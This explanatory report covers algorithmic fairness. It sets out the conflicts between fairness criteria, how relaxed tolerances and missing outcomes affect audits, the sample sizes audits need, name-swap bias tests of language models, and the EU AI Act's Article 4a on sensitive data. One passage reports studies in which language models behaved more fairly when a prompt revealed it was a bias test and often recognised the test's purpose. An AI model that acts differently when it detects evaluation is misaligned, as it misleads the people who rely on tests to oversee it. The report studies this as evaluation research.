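Rearranging gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y), which is x = 0.67 × (1 − y) in group A and x = 0.25 × (1 − y) in group B. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

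Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a different reason. Suppose both groups have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f. A group's selection rate is then p × t + (1 − p) × f, and the difference between the two groups is:

(0.4 − 0.2) × (t − f)

This is zero only if t = f, meaning the software flags correct and false claims at the same rate, so a flag gives no information about whether a claim is false.

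Demographic parity and calibration conflict even more directly. A calibrated score averages 40 in group A and 20 in group B, but demographic parity requires equal averages, so even a perfect score cannot satisfy both. The two criteria are easier to combine at a single threshold, where the lottery that drops half of group A's flags gives both groups equal selection rates and equally reliable flags.

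Smola and Smola show that the conflicts remain if sufficiency replaces calibration. If a score satisfies sufficiency, the provider can relabel each value with the true share of false claims at that value. The relabelled score is calibrated, so the same proofs apply. Predictive parity is a little easier to combine with equalised odds. If the software never flags a correct claim, every claim it flags is false and both false positive rates are zero, so both criteria can hold even if it misses many false claims.

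Smola and Smola trace these results to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and found that they could not all hold. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any method of assigning scores, so the same conflict would arise if the inspectors rated applications by hand.

### Whether a longer checklist helps

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of weaker tests can certify fairness, even if a system can pass them all together, so an assessor cannot use such a list to get around the conflict. Their theorem is mainly about criteria that compare an average between groups, such as the selection rate, which is an average if flagged people count as 1 and everyone else as 0. If the two groups' data differ in any way and the system passes every test on the list, there is always another test that it fails.

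If the only test is that both groups must have the same average score, a system passes when everyone in group A scores 50, while half of group B scores 0 and half scores 100. But at a threshold of 70, it flags nobody in group A and half of group B. The assessor could add the selection rate at 70 as a second test, but a different arrangement of scores would pass both and fail a third. In general, m tests give m equations for the shares of a group with each possible data value, and the requirement that these shares add up to 100% gives one more. Once the data can take m + 2 different values, there are more unknowns than equations, so two different groups can satisfy them all.

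The theorem assumes that the data can take infinitely many values. If a score has only ten possible values, nine well-chosen tests are enough to show that its distribution is the same in both groups. The proofs also cover only two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. They don't cover definitions of fairness based on comparing similar individuals or on what caused a decision. Unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, this one holds even when the base rates are equal.

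"Certifying fairness" here means showing that the two groups' data have identical distributions. Real groups almost never do, so some test will nearly always fail, possibly over something trivial such as how many people in each group apply on a Monday. Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the decision, and that a finite list of tests can certify a limited set of criteria. If the software passes ten tests, the office still can't claim that it is fair, but it can use the tests to learn about the ten things they measure.

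A few good tests can also account for most of the difference between two groups. On the COMPAS data, the best two accounted for about 90% of it by Smola and Smola's measure. Accounting for a similar share took 12 tests on a standard set of US income data and 30 on a Californian one. But these tests were mathematical combinations of the data that few assessors would think to use.

### What changes when near-equality is enough

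Bell and colleagues object that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that are mathematically possible for two groups, using whole percentages and base rates from 1% to 99%. They found 3,640 combinations when all three rates had to match exactly, and 199,314 when the rates could differ by up to 10 percentage points. With a margin of 5 points, many combinations were still possible if the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart.

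The benefits office could use one of these solutions even with base rates of 40% and 20%. Suppose a better version of the software flags 280 of the 400 false claims in group A and 60 of the 600 correct ones. In group B, it flags 150 of the 200 false claims and 40 of the 800 correct ones. Group A then has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, and 82% of its flags are correct. The corresponding figures for group B are 75%, 5% and 79%. The groups differ by no more than 5 percentage points on any of the three measures, although the software still misses more than a quarter of the false claims.

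This counters the claim that only perfect software can come close to meeting the criteria. But an honest applicant in group A is still twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B (10% versus 5%). A margin of 5 points allows this because it is large relative to such low rates. The selection rates, at 34% and 19%, are also far from equal.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, on subjects such as exam results, loans and diabetes, for selections of people that nearly satisfied all three criteria. They tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race, and found such a selection in 29. This shows that suitable selections exist, but the program searched records whose outcomes were already known, and a model that has to predict the outcomes may not be able to find them.

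Solutions were more common when base rates were close to 50%, so an office looking for something rare is less likely to find one. They were less common when the researchers divided people by several characteristics at once, such as race and sex, because that tends to produce larger differences in base rates between groups. A tight budget can help, because an office that investigates only the highest scores will usually have a larger share of correct flags.

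How fast the conflict weakens depends on the size of the tolerance relative to the gap in base rates. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved that if a score is nearly calibrated and nearly equalises two kinds of error, its error rates can't exceed a constant times the tolerance. The conflict therefore fades gradually as the tolerance grows, although their constant is too loose to use in practice. Smola and Smola give a more usable limit for calibrated scores. They compare the groups' average scores twice, once among people with the outcome and once among people without it. The average distance between people's scores and the truth (100 for a false claim, 0 for a correct one) can't exceed the larger of these two gaps divided by the gap in base rates.

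With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, that distance can be at most 25 points. If the office gave everyone their group's base rate as a score, the distance would be 48 points in group A and 32 in group B. The software would have to do considerably better, but it could still be far from perfect. With a tolerance of 1 point, the limit falls to 5 points, which very few real predictions of human behaviour could meet. In Broward County, the base rates were 12 points apart, so a tolerance of 5 points gives a limit of about 42. Using the base rates as scores would give a distance of 48 to 50 points, so the theorem rules out little in that case.

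Pleiss and colleagues were nevertheless pessimistic about relaxing the criteria. They kept calibration and tried to equalise only one error rate, measured by average scores. Their method replaces the scores of randomly chosen people in the more accurately scored group with that group's base rate, so the groups become equal only because one group's predictions get worse. They proved that no other method could meet the same requirements with fewer errors, if the original scores can't be improved. When they equalised false negatives between women and men in US income data, the gap in false positives grew. On the COMPAS data the method could not work, because even replacing every white defendant's score with the base rate would not have produced enough false positives to equalise the groups.

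Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, combined calibrated scores with equal error rates on the same Broward County records. Their result is compatible with that of Pleiss and colleagues because the two teams measured errors differently. Pleiss and colleagues compared average scores, while Reich and Vijaykumar compared decisions, which depend only on which side of the threshold a score falls.

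In the last row of the lottery table, for example, the office wrongly flags a third of honest applicants in each group and finds 75% of false claims in each. It could give flagged people a score of 60 in group A and 36 in group B, and everyone else a score of 20 in group A and 9 in group B. Each score is the rounded percentage of people receiving it whose claims are false, so the scores are calibrated. If the office flags everyone who scores above 30, whatever their group, it makes the same decisions as in the table.

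This works only if, in both groups, the share of false claims is above the threshold among flagged people and below it among everyone else. With the threshold at 70, these scores would produce no flags. Predictive parity also fails, since a flag is correct 60% of the time in group A and 36% in group B. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge this drawback. Their method also changes some scores at random and must process each group separately, so the provider needs to know each person's group.

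### Whether improving one metric must worsen another

The theorems rule out certain combinations of exact or nearly exact equality, but they don't show that improving one metric always makes another worse. Suppose the provider finds better data and raises the share of correct flags from 60% to 90% in both groups, while the software still finds 75% of false claims. By Chouldechova's formula, the false positive rates fall to 5.6% in group A and 2.1% in group B. The gap between them shrinks from 20.8 percentage points to 3.5, and the gap in selection rates shrinks from 25 points to about 17. The true positive rates and the shares of correct flags are still equal across the groups. Honest people in group A are still 2.67 times as likely to be investigated as those in group B, but far fewer honest people in either group are investigated.

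Smola and Smola provide a way to check how much a system's gaps could still shrink. For flags, they add the gap in selection rates to the larger of the two gaps in error rates. This sum can't be smaller than the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates in either group. In the original example, that difference is 62.5 points in group B, so the minimum is 0.2 × 62.5, or 12.5 points. The actual sum is 25 + 20.8, or nearly 46 points. Base rates don't explain a sum that high, so a provider would be wrong to blame all of it on the impossibility theorems.

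The office would reach the minimum if the software became as accurate for group A as it is for group B, with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 12.5%. It would then investigate 75 honest people in group A instead of 200, and nothing would change for group B. Equalised odds would hold, but predictive parity would not, because 80% of the flags in group A would be correct, against 60% in group B. Predictive parity would therefore get worse even though no honest applicant would be worse off.

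Experiments suggest that many systems could be made more accurate, though this isn't always possible. Smola and Smola tested three kinds of method for building fairer models on three datasets, and most of the results fell well short of the theoretical limit. Bell and colleagues cite a study of four public policy problems in which Rodolfa and colleagues evened out false negative rates without reducing the share of flags that were correct.

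Reich and Vijaykumar found something similar in a simulated lending decision. They used US survey data to predict who would keep up with their rent, mortgage and utility bills, and compared people with more and less education. A model without sensitive information, such as demographic details, approved 60% of the reliable payers in the more educated group and 52% in the less educated group. With the full data and their adjustment, the model approved 73% in both groups, and the lender's losses fell by about 10%. The adjusted model also approved more people who went on to miss payments, and the gap between the groups' approval rates for these people grew from 2.8 to 4 percentage points.

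## Which criteria can be calculated before release?

Demographic parity is the easiest of the three main criteria to calculate before release, because it doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct. The benefits office could run the software on last month's applications, apply its threshold of 70 and calculate each group's selection rate within a day, without investigating anyone. It would also need to know which claims were false to calculate equalised odds and calibration.

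| Input | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each person's group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sample of the people to be served | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True outcomes | No | Yes, for flagged and unflagged people | Yes, for people at every score | Yes, but only for flagged people |
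| Who can usually calculate it | Deployer, or a provider that knows the threshold | Whoever has the outcomes, at the deployer's threshold | Provider | Whoever has the outcomes, at the deployer's threshold |

Calibration is a property of the score, so the provider can test it before it has any customers. The other criteria in the table change with the threshold, which the deployer often sets. The provider can still publish each group's selection and error rates at a range of thresholds, so that each deployer can look up the rates for its own threshold. Getting a representative test sample is harder. A provider with excellent test data from one country may know little about applicants in another, and even a good sample can become outdated once the system is in use.

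Being easy to calculate is a poor reason to choose demographic parity, which takes no account of whether the flagged claims are false.

### When nobody knows the true outcomes

Unlike the office in the opening example, real offices mostly investigate the claims they suspect and pay the rest, so they never learn how many of those were false. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Banks have it too, because they only learn whether an applicant repays if they grant the loan.

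Equalised odds can become meaningless when an office investigates only the claims its software flags. Suppose the software flags 300 of the 400 false claims in group A and 150 of the 200 in group B. Every claim the office has confirmed as false or correct is one that the software flagged, so the true and false positive rates both come out at 100% in each group. The software seems to satisfy equalised odds perfectly, although its real false positive rates are 33.3% in group A and 12.5% in group B. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap in true positive rates is always zero when an assessor measures it only on the people a system selected.

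Before release, the known outcomes come from earlier decisions by people, which makes the error harder to spot. Suppose the new software would actually catch 75% of false claims in both groups. In group A, inspectors used to investigate widely and found 300 of the 400 false claims. The software would flag 225 of those 300, or 75%. In group B, inspectors followed up only blatant cases and found 100 of the 200 false claims. The software would flag 90 of those 100, or 90%. The office would measure a gap of 15 points that comes entirely from how its inspectors used to work.

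Several methods can correct for missing outcomes, and they differ in what they assume about the people nobody checked. One method trains a model on the known outcomes, uses it to predict the missing ones, and treats the predictions as true. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this method, which lenders call reject inference. It assumes that two people with the same recorded details are equally likely to have made a false claim, whether or not an inspector investigated them. That assumption fails if inspectors chose whom to investigate partly because of something that isn't in the file, such as an applicant's manner at the counter.

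Valdrighi and colleagues show that the resulting distortion depends on how many people in each group have unknown outcomes and how wrong the predictions are for them. In group A, the software missed 100 false claims. If the model predicts only 50, the measured true positive rate rises from 75% to 86% (300 out of 350). If the predictions for group B are right, its rate stays at 75%, and the office measures an 11-point gap even though the two groups' true rates are equal.

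Another method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to known cases that resemble the unchecked ones. If inspectors investigated one in ten applicants of a certain type, each investigated applicant counts as ten. This method needs the same assumption as predicting the outcomes, and inspectors must also have had some chance of investigating every type of applicant. If they never investigated pensioners, there are no pensioner cases to weight. If they investigated one pensioner in 500, each case counts as 500, so a single unusual one could greatly change the result.

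An assessor who doesn't trust either assumption can calculate the best and worst cases instead. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) includes an analysis of this kind on Dutch census data, in which the unseen outcomes can take any value. The resulting ranges can be too wide to use. Group A has 500 unflagged claims, and depending on how many are false, its true positive rate is between 37.5% and 100%. For group B, with 750 unflagged claims, the range is 17% to 100%. If the office assumes that unflagged claims are at most half as likely to be false as flagged ones, the ranges shrink to 67% to 100% for group A and 40% to 100% for group B, which are still too wide to show much about the gap between the groups. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

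Collecting the missing outcomes, where possible, is better than any of these. The office could run the software for a few months without acting on the scores, while inspectors investigate a random sample of applications. This assumes only that the inspectors judge claims correctly. Checking a random 200 of group A's unflagged claims would be enough to estimate the group's true positive rate to within about five points, but some honest people would face an investigation just for the test. A bank would have to lend to people it would normally refuse, which costs money and can leave borrowers with debts they can't repay.

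### When the outcome comes late or measures the wrong thing

Some outcomes take years to observe. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulates audits of a model that predicts whether people released on parole in the US state of Georgia will reoffend within three years. To get complete outcomes for such a model, an assessor has to use data on people released at least three years ago and assume that they resemble the people released now.

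A lender could avoid the wait by counting missed payments in the first six months instead of defaults. This assumes that early missed payments are an equally good sign of default in both groups. If 60% of eventual defaulters in group A miss an early payment but only 30% of those in group B do, group B will look safer than it is.

An outcome that is available before release can still be the wrong one to measure. A well-known case is a US healthcare algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It used predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for need when selecting patients for extra care. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated their needs (*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*). Without the flawed proxy, the figure for Black patients receiving extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%,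 according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A calibration test can easily miss a poorly chosen prediction target. If Black and white patients with the same score later have the same costs, the score is calibrated for cost, even if the Black patients are sicker. More cost data would not reveal the problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this label bias, and has assessors ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The usual correction is to repeat the test with a more direct measure, such as the number of chronic illnesses. But that assumes doctors are equally likely to diagnose an existing illness in both groups, which is doubtful if one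 group sees doctors less.

The benefits office has a milder version of this problem, because the claims it records as false are those an inspector judged to be false. If inspectors mistake clumsy form-filling for fraud, the base rate will be inflated for applicants who struggle with the language. In experiments, *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) found that wrong labels can push the metrics in either direction. Labels that inflated one group's fraud rate skewed the false positive rates against that group. When wrong labels happened to make the groups' fraud rates look equal, models tended to do well on both false positive and true positive rates.

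### How many cases are enough

Even with perfect records, a small test gives an uncertain result. For a rate p measured on n people, the usual 95% interval extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the true positive rate is 75% when measured on 50 false claims, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%. With 800 false claims, the margin is about 3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Only false claims count toward this sample size, so if one claim in five is false, the office needs 250 verified applications to get 50 false claims and 4,000 to get 800.

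Suppose the office has 4,000 verified applications. Half are from women, one in eight is from an ethnic minority, and 20% of the claims in every group are false.

| Group | Applications | False claims | 95% interval around a rate of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,000 | 800 | ±3 points |
| Women | 2,000 | 400 | ±4 points |
| Ethnic minority | 500 | 100 | ±8 points |
| Women in the ethnic minority | 250 | 50 | ±12 points |

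The office would need 64,000 applications to measure the last group as precisely as the whole sample. It can't skip the group, because discrimination may occur only at the intersection of two characteristics, as Meding points out. Suppose the applicants are all honest and include equal numbers of minority women, minority men, majority women and majority men. The software wrongly flags 15% of minority women and majority men, but 5% of minority men and majority women. The rate is then 10% for both women and men, and 10% for both the minority and the majority. Neither comparison reveals that minority women are three times as likely as minority men to face a needless investigation.

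Testing every combination of groups can produce false alarms. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, and even if the software treats them all identically, about two will fall outside a 95% interval by chance. The office could test only combinations where it has reason to expect harm, or check an alarming result on new data before acting on it.

The gap between two groups' rates is more uncertain than either rate. With 50 false claims in each group, the interval for the gap is about 17 points either way, which is too wide to check a tolerance of 5 points. One simulation in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) has true positive rates of 95% and 90%, a base rate of 20% in both groups, and a smaller group that makes up 20% of the data. If the smaller group has the 90% rate, the standard formula gives an interval of 5 points either way with about 3,900 people whose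 outcomes are known, which is only just enough to distinguish the gap from zero. Measuring the gap to within one point would take about 98,000 people.

Calibration can need even more data, because the assessor has to check it at every score. If 1,000 people in a group are spread evenly over ten score bands, each band has only 100 people. If 20% of the claims in a band are false, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 8 percentage points either way.

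Demographic parity can be calculated without outcome data, but the result is unreliable if the sample is too small. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model whose selection rates for Black and white people differed by 7 points. In more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, the wrong group appeared to be disadvantaged, and with 500 people, this happened in 25% of samples. Sampling error would cause fewer reversals if the model were fixed, so some of them probably occurred because the team retrained the model on different splits of the data. Even the samples of 500 were much larger than many subgroups in a benefits office would be.

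A provider can often gather more data than a single deployer can, either by pooling verified cases from several customers or by seeking out more cases from small groups. Pooling is valid only if the customers' applicants and inspectors are similar enough.

### What can be tested in a general-purpose language model

The benefits software has one task, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be used for many, from writing recipes to assessing job applications. Until someone gives it a task, there is no threshold, true outcome or group of applicants, so none of the criteria in the table can be calculated.

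*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that better measurement wouldn't solve this. A language model learns from text rather than a database of people, so its training data doesn't define a population to test on. The model may also need to behave differently in different uses. A lender may want it to ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need it to take a patient's sex into account. And two models that each pass a fairness test can still fail when combined.

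Their argument is convincing for the model itself but weaker for a particular use of it, and they themselves recommend testing in specific contexts. Suppose an employer has a language model rate CVs from 1 to 5 and interviews everyone who gets at least a 4. The employer can then calculate selection rates, because it has scores, a threshold and a set of applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) similarly compared several language models with a hiring company's own model on real CVs, for both accuracy and adverse impact. Error rates are still difficult to calculate because employers only learn how well someone does the job if they hire them.

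In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues show how much the threshold matters even then. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. When only a rating of 5 counted as a success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. When 4 or 5 counted, white applicants did better, and at 3 or above the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and they couldn't show whether the model was biased, because one group's applicants might have been better qualified.

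To separate the two explanations, researchers give the model pairs of applications that are identical except for a detail that signals a group, usually the name. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), for example, used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same income, credit score and loan, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. A paired test doesn't require real applicants or outcomes, so anyone with access to the model can run it before release.

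A name-swap test shows whether changing the name changes the system's answer, which none of the three criteria measure. Demographic parity, for example, compares results between the actual groups of applicants. A system that deleted all names would pass the name-swap test but could still reject more women by marking down career breaks. Gaebler and colleagues call such tests a conservative measure of disparate impact, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination.

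The largest recent test of hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), found that the direction of bias has changed. The study gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. The 13 newer models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favor of Black-sounding names. The study used the same prompt for every model, so it can't show whether another prompt would have given different results.

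The average gap also doesn't show how many individual decisions changed. With the small Meta model that had the 3.01-point gap, the two applications in a pair got different answers in 3,643 cases, or 15% of the time. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average because they went both ways, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of her name.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In 40,726 requests, the models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero. This is good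 evidence that names don't have large effects in simple tests of these models, but the study used only 12 basic profiles per field and couldn't rule out small effects in the lending and triage rankings.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested lending recommendations by varying the stated race and credit score in real US mortgage applications. The main model, GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approval less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, by 8.5 points at average credit scores and 13.3 points at low ones. Similar patterns appeared across eight models, and also when only a name or a city hinted at race. These models are older than most of those in the 2026 hiring studies, so the results don't show that racial disparities are worse in lending than in hiring.

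### How far the prompt changes the result

The deployer's prompt affects a language model's results as much as the choice of threshold affects the results of a scoring model. When Bowen and colleagues told the model to "use no bias", the gap in approvals disappeared, and the gap in recommended interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found differences by race in 51% of cases when the prompt gave only the applicant's race and credit score, a higher share than in its other lending experiment.

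An instruction that prevents discrimination in a test may fail in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and had them screen real CVs with changed names. With a plain prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interview at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than white candidates when the prompt described Meta. In one smaller model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

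Prompting the models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. None of the explanations mentioned race or sex, so an employer reading them would have found nothing wrong. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their results don't show whether newer models still have this problem.

Rewording a prompt seems to matter less in hiring tests. Gaebler and colleagues found the same general pattern with several versions of their prompt, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect from two paraphrases. They initially seemed to have found a large effect, but the Black and white names had been attached to different applications. The order of candidates mattered more. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to the largest they measured for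 any group.

Other kinds of bias test are less stable. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked models to respond to statements, using five wordings with the same meaning. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Some of this was random, since over three tries 6.3% of answers changed with identical wording, compared with 10.5% with different wordings. Each model's overall bias score also moved by 5 to 14 points depending on the wording, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. Such a test could therefore help a deployer choose between two models, but it couldn't show that either one meets a tolerance of 5 points.

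Models may also behave better when the prompt reveals that it is a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to testing and gender. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications side by side under different names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked the purpose of the task, the models described a test of fairness or bias in 89% of their answers. But they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not proof of a hidden preference. The researchers got usable rankings only by mixing in applications of different quality, which made the test much harder to recognise.

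Sometimes a model only supplies information for someone else's decision. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) tested five small models that summarised 250 invented CVs, each under four names typical of different ethnic groups. Each model's summaries scored almost equally across the groups on a standard measure of quality. Another language model then played a hiring manager who read only the summaries. With summaries from the model that had scored best for quality, the manager chose white candidates about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones, although the CVs were the same. The gap shrank considerably when the summarising model didn't see the names. A human manager might react differently, but to find out, the employer would have to test the summaries and the manager's decisions together.

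## Can the assessor get data on protected groups?

The benefits office probably knows its applicants' ages and sexes, because it needs them to process claims. It may never have asked about their ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. Without that information, it can't compare false positive rates, or any other rate, across those groups. EU data protection law limits how the office can get this data.

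### What the GDPR forbids and the AI Act allows

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations from processing sensitive personal data unless an exception applies. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the list of sensitive data, which covers race or ethnic origin, health, sex life, sexual orientation, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Age and sex aren't on the list, so the office can compare women with men under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and most disabilities (as health data) are on it, even though discrimination law protects people on all of these grounds.

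One exception is explicit consent. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that people must give it freely, and job applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national data protection authorities, considers free consent unlikely when one side has so much power over the other. People who depend on a benefits office are in a similar position.

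Another exception covers processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 used this exception in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. Deployers had no such permission. Article 10(5) never applied, because the European Parliament and Council deleted it before its start date. Article 4a replaced it on 27 July 2026 and covers many more organisations:

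| Who | What biases they may look for | Must they look? |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Those that Article 10(2)(f) and (g) require them to examine and correct in training, validation and testing data | Yes, under Article 10, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | Not under Article 4a |
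| Providers and deployers of other AI systems and models | The same as deployers of high-risk systems | Not under Article 4a |

Summaries of the change can mislead on the last column. Law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) states that the amendment creates no obligation to detect bias. In the regulation, the sentence to that effect applies only to the paragraph on deployers and other systems. Providers of high-risk systems still have a duty to detect bias under Article 10, and Article 4a already applies so that they can prepare for it.

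The permission for deployers is also broader in that it isn't limited to data sets. It mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, so it seems to cover checks on a system in use. A provider that wants to monitor its high-risk system after release may not have this permission, because the paragraph for such providers refers to data sets, and the only providers the other paragraph covers are those of systems that aren't high-risk. He et al., writing about the proposal, thought the exception wouldn't cover monitoring outputs at all. That is hard to reconcile with the final wording for deployers, though no court has ruled on it.

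A separate proposal would amend Article 9 to add an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes this from deliberately using such data to look for bias. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and still had to negotiate with Parliament.

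### The conditions in Article 4a

Everyone who relies on Article 4a has to meet the same conditions. The processing must be strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, not just useful. If the benefits office only plans to compare women with men, it can't justify recording religion as well.

Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job effectively. Synthetic data are records that software generates to resemble real ones. Zaccour and colleagues tested four generators in their simulated audits, and whenever the real data showed a gap between racial groups, the synthetic data understated it. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, suggested parity however large the real gap was. The office could cite this as evidence that synthetic records are inadequate. Anonymised data could be a bigger obstacle. If another body can supply reliable counts for each ethnic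 group, the office will struggle to show that it needs each applicant's ethnic origin.

The office must also set technical limits on re-use and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. It could keep ethnic origin in a separate file that the inspectors' software can't read. Only authorised staff with confidentiality obligations may access the data, and the office must document that access.

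Under the AI Act, the data may not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties", which is stricter than Orrick's description of "limits on onward sharing". The office therefore can't send its file to the provider or to a university for testing. It's less clear whether the office can hire a contractor to do the analysis on its instructions. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes such contractors, but the AI Act uses the term "other parties" and doesn't define it.

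The office has to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It may then have to collect the data again for next year's test, and it can't rerun an old test if someone disputes the result. It can keep anonymous counts, so before deleting the data it should decide which thresholds and combinations of groups it wants counts for.

Finally, the office must explain in its GDPR records why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data wouldn't have worked. It could reuse that explanation in its impact assessment.

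Article 4a doesn't give the office any data. Applicants don't have to answer the office's questions, and other public bodies don't have to share their records with it.

### Surveys, registers and guesses from names

The most direct method is a voluntary survey, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the software flags 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 250 of 1,000 in group B. In group B, 60% of both flagged and unflagged applicants answer the survey. In group A, 60% of unflagged applicants answer, but only 20% of flagged applicants do, because they distrust the office. The office then has answers from 100 flagged and 300 unflagged people in group A, and from 150 flagged and 450 unflagged people in group B. Among those who answered, 25% were flagged in each group, although the true rates are 50% in group A and 25% in group B.

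Asking before the decision would prevent the outcome from influencing who answers, but applicants may then worry that their answers will count against them. Weighting can correct for differences the office can observe, such as age or education, but not for distrust that depends on ethnic origin itself. In that case, He and colleagues suggest reporting a range based on different assumptions about the people who didn't answer, though the range may be too wide to act on.

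A national statistics office may already hold the missing information. The benefits office could send it a list of applicants, with codes that allow matching and a note of who was flagged. The statistics office would link the list to its own records and return only a table of counts. The benefits office would never receive applicants' ethnic origin, so this arrangement fits the ban on sharing better than sending sensitive data out would. But national law has to allow the linkage, and many registers record the country where a person or their parents were born, not their ethnic origin or religion, so a person whose grandparents immigrated may be counted with the majority. Statistics offices also often withhold very small counts, which are the ones an assessor needs for people who belong to two minorities.

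Assessors can also guess people's groups from their names and addresses. US regulators and lenders have used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines the ethnic make-up of people who share a surname and of the neighbourhood. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and members of group A are three times as likely as members of group B to live in a certain neighbourhood. The odds that someone with that surname and address belongs to group A are 1.5 × 3, or 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. The method needs reliable figures on surnames by ethnic group, which many European countries don't publish.

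Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. In this example, the method puts 20% of each group in the wrong one:

| | Guessed to be in A | Guessed to be in B |
|---|---|---|
| Actually in A (50% flagged) | 800 people, 400 flagged | 200 people, 100 flagged |
| Actually in B (25% flagged) | 200 people, 50 flagged | 800 people, 200 flagged |
| Measured selection rate | 45% | 30% |

The real gap is 25 points, but the office measures 15. If a is the share of people guessed to be in A who really are, and b is the same share for B, then:

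measured gap = real gap × (a + b − 1)

Here that is 25 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 1), or 15 points. The distortion is worse when one group is a small minority. If only 100 of 1,000 applicants are in group A and the method is wrong equally often, it assigns 80 members of A and 180 members of B to group A. Most of the people it assigns to A then belong to B, and the measured gap falls to 7 points.

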